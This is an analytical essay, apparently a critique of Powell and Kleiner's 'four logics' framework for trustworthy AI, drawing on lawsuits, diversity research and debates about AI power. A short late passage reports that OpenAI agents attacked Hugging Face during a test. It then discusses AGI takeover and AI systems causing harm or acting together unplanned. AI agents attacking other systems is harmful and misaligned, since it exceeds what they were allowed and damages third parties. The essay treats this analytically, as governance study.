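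The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. The Hague court reasoned similarly about the Dutch State. If foreseeability is the test, a company gains much less by not knowing, so the strategy of Kleiner's client stops working.

The American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits had filed the other lawsuit four days earlier, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. A November 2026 article in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

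The nonprofits argue from social justice logic, which puts people's safety before profit, but they rely on commercial law. Bonta relies on the same body of law, along with public nuisance law. Commercial law suits him better because public prosecutors can sue over unfair competition without having lost money or property, and they can ask for civil penalties. Since 2004, private plaintiffs in California have had to show such a loss of their own. So nonprofits that fear for humanity must show that they were financially injured before a court will consider the rest of their argument.

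The two suits also ask for different things. Bonta objects to how OpenAI developed its models, and better safeguards could in principle satisfy him. The nonprofits want five companies to stop. The state has more reason to compromise, because it also benefits from the industry's jobs and taxes. Bonta's office negotiated with OpenAI in 2025 and let it restructure in return for commitments that included safety. This fits Powell's remark that companies work more readily with government than with social justice groups, although the agreement didn't prevent a lawsuit about a year later.

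The nonprofits' use of the leaders' warnings could discourage future warnings. If a chief executive's public statement about danger becomes evidence against the company, its lawyers will advise the next chief executive to say less. The public would then lose some of its best information about the risks, and the companies would have another reason for the secrecy that Powell and Kleiner describe.

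## The argument for using all four logics, and the objections

Powell and Kleiner end the chapter that Berrett-Koehler put online by arguing that anyone who wants trustworthy AI should keep all four logics in mind at once. They don't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. None of the four logics is inherently right or wrong.
2. Each logic shows its holders only part of the risk.
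3. None of the logics is in control of AI.
4. People who learn to understand the other logics trust one another more, and this makes AI as a whole more trustworthy.
5. So people who judge each use of AI by all four logics are much more likely to create systems that "work for more people".

Powell and Kleiner never say outright that each logic shows only part of the risk, but the argument depends on this premise, because consulting a second logic is useful only if the first one missed something. It is also the most plausible premise. In the invented example of the benefits tool, 4,950 innocent people did not show up in either of the figures that an engineer and a manager would look at first.

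The step from trust to trustworthiness is weaker. An engineer, a manager and an official could trust one another completely and still approve a tool that ruins people. Kleiner draws this distinction himself in *The Human Reckoning*, a 2026 interview with the consulting firm RGP. He thinks the better question is what would make a system worth trusting, and he gives four conditions. People must be able to see how the system reached its conclusion, its information must be accurate or come with a warning, its guardrails must work, and a specific person must answer for the result and be able to change it if someone contests it. Mutual understanding might help people agree on these conditions, but it doesn't satisfy any of them.

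### Persuasion and balance

Powell also made a more tactical claim to CXOTalk, that to persuade people you have to know what matters to them, what matters less, and what you can use as leverage. In early 2024 she thought the European Union's regulators had been the most successful at this. She may well be right, but the skill helps anyone who has it. A lobbyist who understands what officials worry about can use it to weaken a safety law. The tactical claim could therefore be true even if the argument for trustworthy AI failed.

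That argument depends on some idea of balance, but the chapter gives no weights and no rule for deadlock. Suppose balance means weighing the four logics against one another. The engineers in the screening example could wrongly flag 2,475 fewer people, but they would miss 100 more frauds. The change is worth making only if missing one fraud is less than about 25 times as bad as wrongly flagging one honest person. An official and an activist could both consider all four logics and still disagree about the change, because the official thinks missing a fraud is 50 times as bad and the activist thinks it is 5 times as bad.

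Balance could instead mean that each logic has a veto. A single objector could then stop a new tool from being launched, but could also stop changes to a tool already in use, so a deadlock would leave existing tools as they are. If balance only means that everyone gets a hearing, the decision stays with whoever already had the authority to make it.

### Creative friction

Powell and Kleiner offer a procedure rather than a formula. Kleiner told Imaginize World that when the four logics "come together in a room", the resulting creative friction lets people get through a dilemma reasonably.

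Powell says a diverse group takes longer to decide because somebody is always asking whether the others have thought of something, and the eventual decision tends to cover more people. By diversity she means differences of culture, education and neurological make-up as well as race and sex. She would also have developers ask the communities a system is meant for to imagine the best and worst it could do. The developers would then hedge against the whole range. She admits that this takes time, energy and often money, but points out that companies can make money from what the communities tell them. That gives managers a reason to consult the communities, who then have reason to ask who will own the results.

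None of this works if people are afraid to speak. Berrett-Koehler's description of the book pairs creative friction with psychological safety, which means anyone involved in developing software can raise a problem without fear of reprisal. This would help warnings reach senior executives instead of getting lost on the way up.

Kleiner gave RGP a list of questions for leaders to ask before they automate anything:

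- What does the work produce that someone wants?
- Has anyone done something like it before, and what did they learn?
- What are we missing?
- If you were one of the people affected, what would the system do to you, and what would you want it to avoid?
- How will we know when it fails?
- Who will be accountable?
- Whose data trained it, and would they recognise themselves in the result?
- What infrastructure does it need?

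Kleiner doesn't sort these questions by logic, but engineering, corporate and social justice logic are all easy to find in them. Government logic is harder to find, since only the question about accountability comes close to it and none of the questions mentions the law. Leaders can also imagine being one of the people affected without asking any of those people, so this exercise takes less effort than the one Powell describes. Kleiner doesn't say which answers should stop a project. He says outsiders can't find out how companies use the answers, because that information is proprietary.

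### CRISPR as a model

Powell and Kleiner's model for this kind of conversation is the debate over CRISPR gene editing that Jennifer Doudna called for. They note that 30 countries ban or severely restrict research on heritable changes to the human genome. Some of these bans are older than CRISPR, though, including Germany's, which dates from 1990.

They conclude that no agreement has completely halted a technology, but that people have rethought or reduced many of the dangers. The later history of CRISPR fits this. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

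Powell goes further than the chapter when she compares CRISPR with AI. She told CXOTalk that Doudna had said "we are not releasing it now". But Doudna and her colleagues had published the method in 2012, and laboratories around the world were already using it. In 2015 Doudna asked only for a pause in its clinical use on human embryos. In 2023, thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI models. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month, but otherwise, Powell says, "we didn't pause, we accelerated". She blames our "capitalistic human DNA".

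A simpler explanation is that Doudna asked scientists to give up one use of CRISPR that hardly anyone was selling, and the rest of the business carried on, while the AI letter asked companies to stop developing their main product. Bans on particular uses of AI, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, are closer to what Doudna wanted, and lawmakers did pass them.

### David Stark's research

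Powell's evidence for creative friction comes from David Stark, a sociologist at Columbia, where she wrote her thesis. Her 2023 slides have the heading "Dr. David Stark's Research" just before "More Diverse Teams Deliver", followed by the four logics. She doesn't name a publication, but she probably means the experiment in *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014), which Stark lists among his own work on his web page *Diversity and Performance*.

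The researchers randomly assigned 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America to 30 markets of six traders each, 16 ethnically homogeneous and 14 diverse. Everyone in a homogeneous market belonged to the region's dominant ethnic group, while a diverse market had at least one trader from a minority. The six traders saw one another in a waiting room and then went to separate cubicles, where they got all the information they needed to calculate the stocks' true value. After a test of their pricing skills, they traded for real money over ten rounds. They could see every offer and sale, but not who had made it, and they couldn't talk to one another.

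Prices matched true values 58% better, in relative terms, in the diverse markets. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100%, the gap was about 30 percentage points in each region. Traders in homogeneous markets were more willing to accept inflated prices, and their bubbles burst more severely. The two groups had done equally well on the test beforehand. Levine and colleagues think people trust the judgement of their own ethnic group too much, and that the mere presence of a minority therefore made everyone more careful.

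In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, the finance professor Varma (2014) found the theory persuasive but the experiment unconvincing. He argued that because no market consisted entirely of minority traders, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of diversity from that of the minority traders themselves, who may have been exceptionally able. The test results partly address this objection, since they should have shown any large difference in ability. But one very good trader might still improve the prices in a market of six.

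Results from experiments of this type also warrant caution. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) retested 17 claims from experimental asset markets with much larger samples. They could reproduce only three of the 14 results that were originally statistically significant. The failures they name concern emotions, self-control and gender, which doesn't refute the finding about ethnicity but does make it less safe to rely on a single study of 30 markets.

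Even if the finding is right, it gives the four logics little support. The traders all wanted to make money, and the researchers could compare each stock's price with its true value. A manager and an activist may want different things, and nobody can look up how much harm a wrongful accusation does. The traders also couldn't argue, which is most of what creative friction involves. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, a later philosophical analysis, reasonably treats their bids and sales as a form of communication, but a trader can't use a bid to explain an objection.

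Levine and colleagues also distinguish their explanation from the more familiar idea that people with different perspectives and skills each contribute something, which is the benefit Powell and Kleiner hope for. They warn that friction can cause conflict and say that groups need rules and institutions to deal with it. The missing rule for deadlock would be one such rule.

Stark's earlier book, *The sense of dissonance* (2009), comes closer to the four logics. He studied a Hungarian machine-tool company, a New York internet start-up and a Wall Street bank that lost its trading room on 11 September 2001. In each, people judged value by competing standards, and Stark argues that this friction helped the company change and cope with an uncertain market. But these are benefits to the company. If a bank trades better because its employees disagree, that serves corporate logic but doesn't necessarily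 make the public safer.

Rice Business, however, reports that Daan van Knippenberg, a management professor there, found little evidence that outcomes improve when leaders disagree on strategy. He advises leaders on how to discuss strategy openly when their views differ, so the quality of the discussion may matter more than the amount of disagreement.

### Whether any logic is in control

The claim that none of the logics is in control is the easiest to attack, and the same chapter contains some of the evidence against it. Casey Cerretani calls it "an enormous power" that there are just three cloud providers for the whole world, and says perhaps two will win in the end.

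Arsalan Khan, a CXOTalk listener, told Powell that however many people help to write a code of ethics, business executives decide what is ethical and whether to enforce it. Powell agreed. If that's right, bringing the four logics together inside a company gives its executives better advice but doesn't reduce their power to ignore it.

*Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, argues that "the logics of a few dominant tech firms" have shaped the whole field of AI from the start. Researchers came to treat bigger models as better, which suited the companies that already controlled most of the data, computing power and talent. The institute also doubts that AI works well. Those doubts have dated badly, but the institute says its argument about power doesn't depend on them.

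Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, say that an "engineering elite" holds the power. Their example is the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI for the language model GPT-3, developed by a staff of about 150. They estimate that Soviet planners in 1975 directed roughly as much investment per employee. They and the AI Now Institute disagree about whether engineers or owners are in charge, but both say that the same few companies hold the power.

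Powell and Kleiner could best reply that having the most power is different from being in control. The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

No logic always wins, but this is too weak to support Powell and Kleiner's advice that everyone should make the same effort to understand everyone else. Activists need to understand how managers think to get anywhere, but managers can often carry on as before without understanding activists.

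Powell and Kleiner recommend judging AI one use at a time, which the AI Now Institute also objects to. It calls the question of whether a particular system is good or bad "blinkered", and would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. A thousand tools could each pass a review by all four logics even if a single company supplied them all. Powell and Kleiner's sixth principle, which favours loosely coupled systems, partly answers this objection, because a reviewer could count dependence on one supplier as a risk. But someone would still have to assess that dependence across all the tools together, which a review of a single tool doesn't do.

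### Rights as limits

If no logic is inherently right or wrong, people's rights are one consideration among several. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that rights are trumps, meaning that they usually override appeals to the general good. On his view, the company in the screening example can't justify stopping an innocent person's payments by pointing to the money it saves. Social justice logic includes the same kind of demand, so someone who agrees to balance it against profit has already given up part of it.

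Powell comes closest to a defence when she cites the Moral Machine, an online MIT experiment in which people choose whom a driverless car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone. She told CXOTalk that the answers differ so much between cultures that it is hard to see how anyone could program a moral compass into a machine. But disagreement doesn't show that every answer is equally good. Her own slides also list three preferences as points of global consensus: saving more lives, saving humans over pets, and saving children over adults.

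She could make the better reply that rights conflict with one another. Powell and Kleiner point out that the same digital tools help both human traffickers and the people who hunt them. A search of private messages might free a victim and violate the privacy of thousands of innocent people, so somebody has to weigh one right against another. This shows that people can't always treat rights as absolute, but it gives no reason to weigh them against a company's profits. The AI Act handles the problem by banning some uses and allowing other risky ones under conditions. Powell and Kleiner could similarly use social justice logic to set a few limits first, then use all four logics for whatever remains.

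### AI systems as actors

All four logics belong to people. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a different set of four: people, the state, enterprises and AI systems. They argue that some AI systems now exercise power directly, by deciding who gets a loan or what news people see, and that society needs checks and balances among all four actors. They don't claim that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. Their scheme has no separate category for engineers, and instead includes the systems engineers build.

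The omission is more noticeable because the first A in "Triple-A", Powell and Kleiner's own term for AI, stands for "autonomous". Powell raised part of the problem in 2024, when she described a group of AI agents that had written a playable computer game in five minutes by checking one another's work, and asked what would happen when agents from different companies interacted. One example came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Engineering and corporate logic may explain why OpenAI ran the test as it did, but they don't explain what the agents did once it started.

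The best reason to leave AI systems out is that people should answer for them. If an AI system counts as an actor, a company may find it easier to blame the system. The AI Dilemma treats people as part of every AI system, so it can attribute responsibility for the agents' behaviour to OpenAI. That settles who should answer for the harm, but a company that wants to prevent the next attack still has to study how the agents behave.

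Kleiner told RGP that he is "not too concerned" about artificial general intelligence taking over the world, because the world will be "too pluralistic". Even if a few companies own the platforms, he expects enough people to use AI for their own ends to keep things "reasonably chaotic". He would rather people imagined what humans will do with this power than what AI will do to them.

Pluralism is a reason to doubt that one system will take over everything, but it is less reassuring about many systems that each do some damage, or that work together in ways nobody planned. Kleiner's own analogy supports this concern. He says people once feared that airplanes would fall out of the sky, but didn't think to fear that they would spread viruses. No airline decided to spread a virus, so someone asking what humans will do with airplanes could easily have missed that risk.

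### Reception

Reviewers and readers have mostly liked the book. Kirkus Reviews found that Powell and Kleiner "convincingly argue" for integrating the four perspectives, and that readers who want a single-volume introduction "could do no better". The review summarises the logics but mentions none of the objections above. Kleiner's website quotes Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School, who calls the authors wise and careful guides. Publishers choose such endorsements to sell books, so hers is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

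Jane McConnell, who hosts Imaginize World and spent more than 20 years advising large organisations, told Kleiner that she wished she had known about the four logics 20 years earlier, but that her experience made her sceptical that "a lot of these good things can actually happen". When she later doubted that countries could govern AI together, Kleiner replied that the alternative was so dire that he had to assume enough people were working on the problem, which is a reason to keep trying but doesn't make success more likely.

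No scholar appears to have published a test of the framework. Researchers could test it by giving the same AI system to two sets of review teams, asking only one set to use the four logics, and comparing the harms each set finds.
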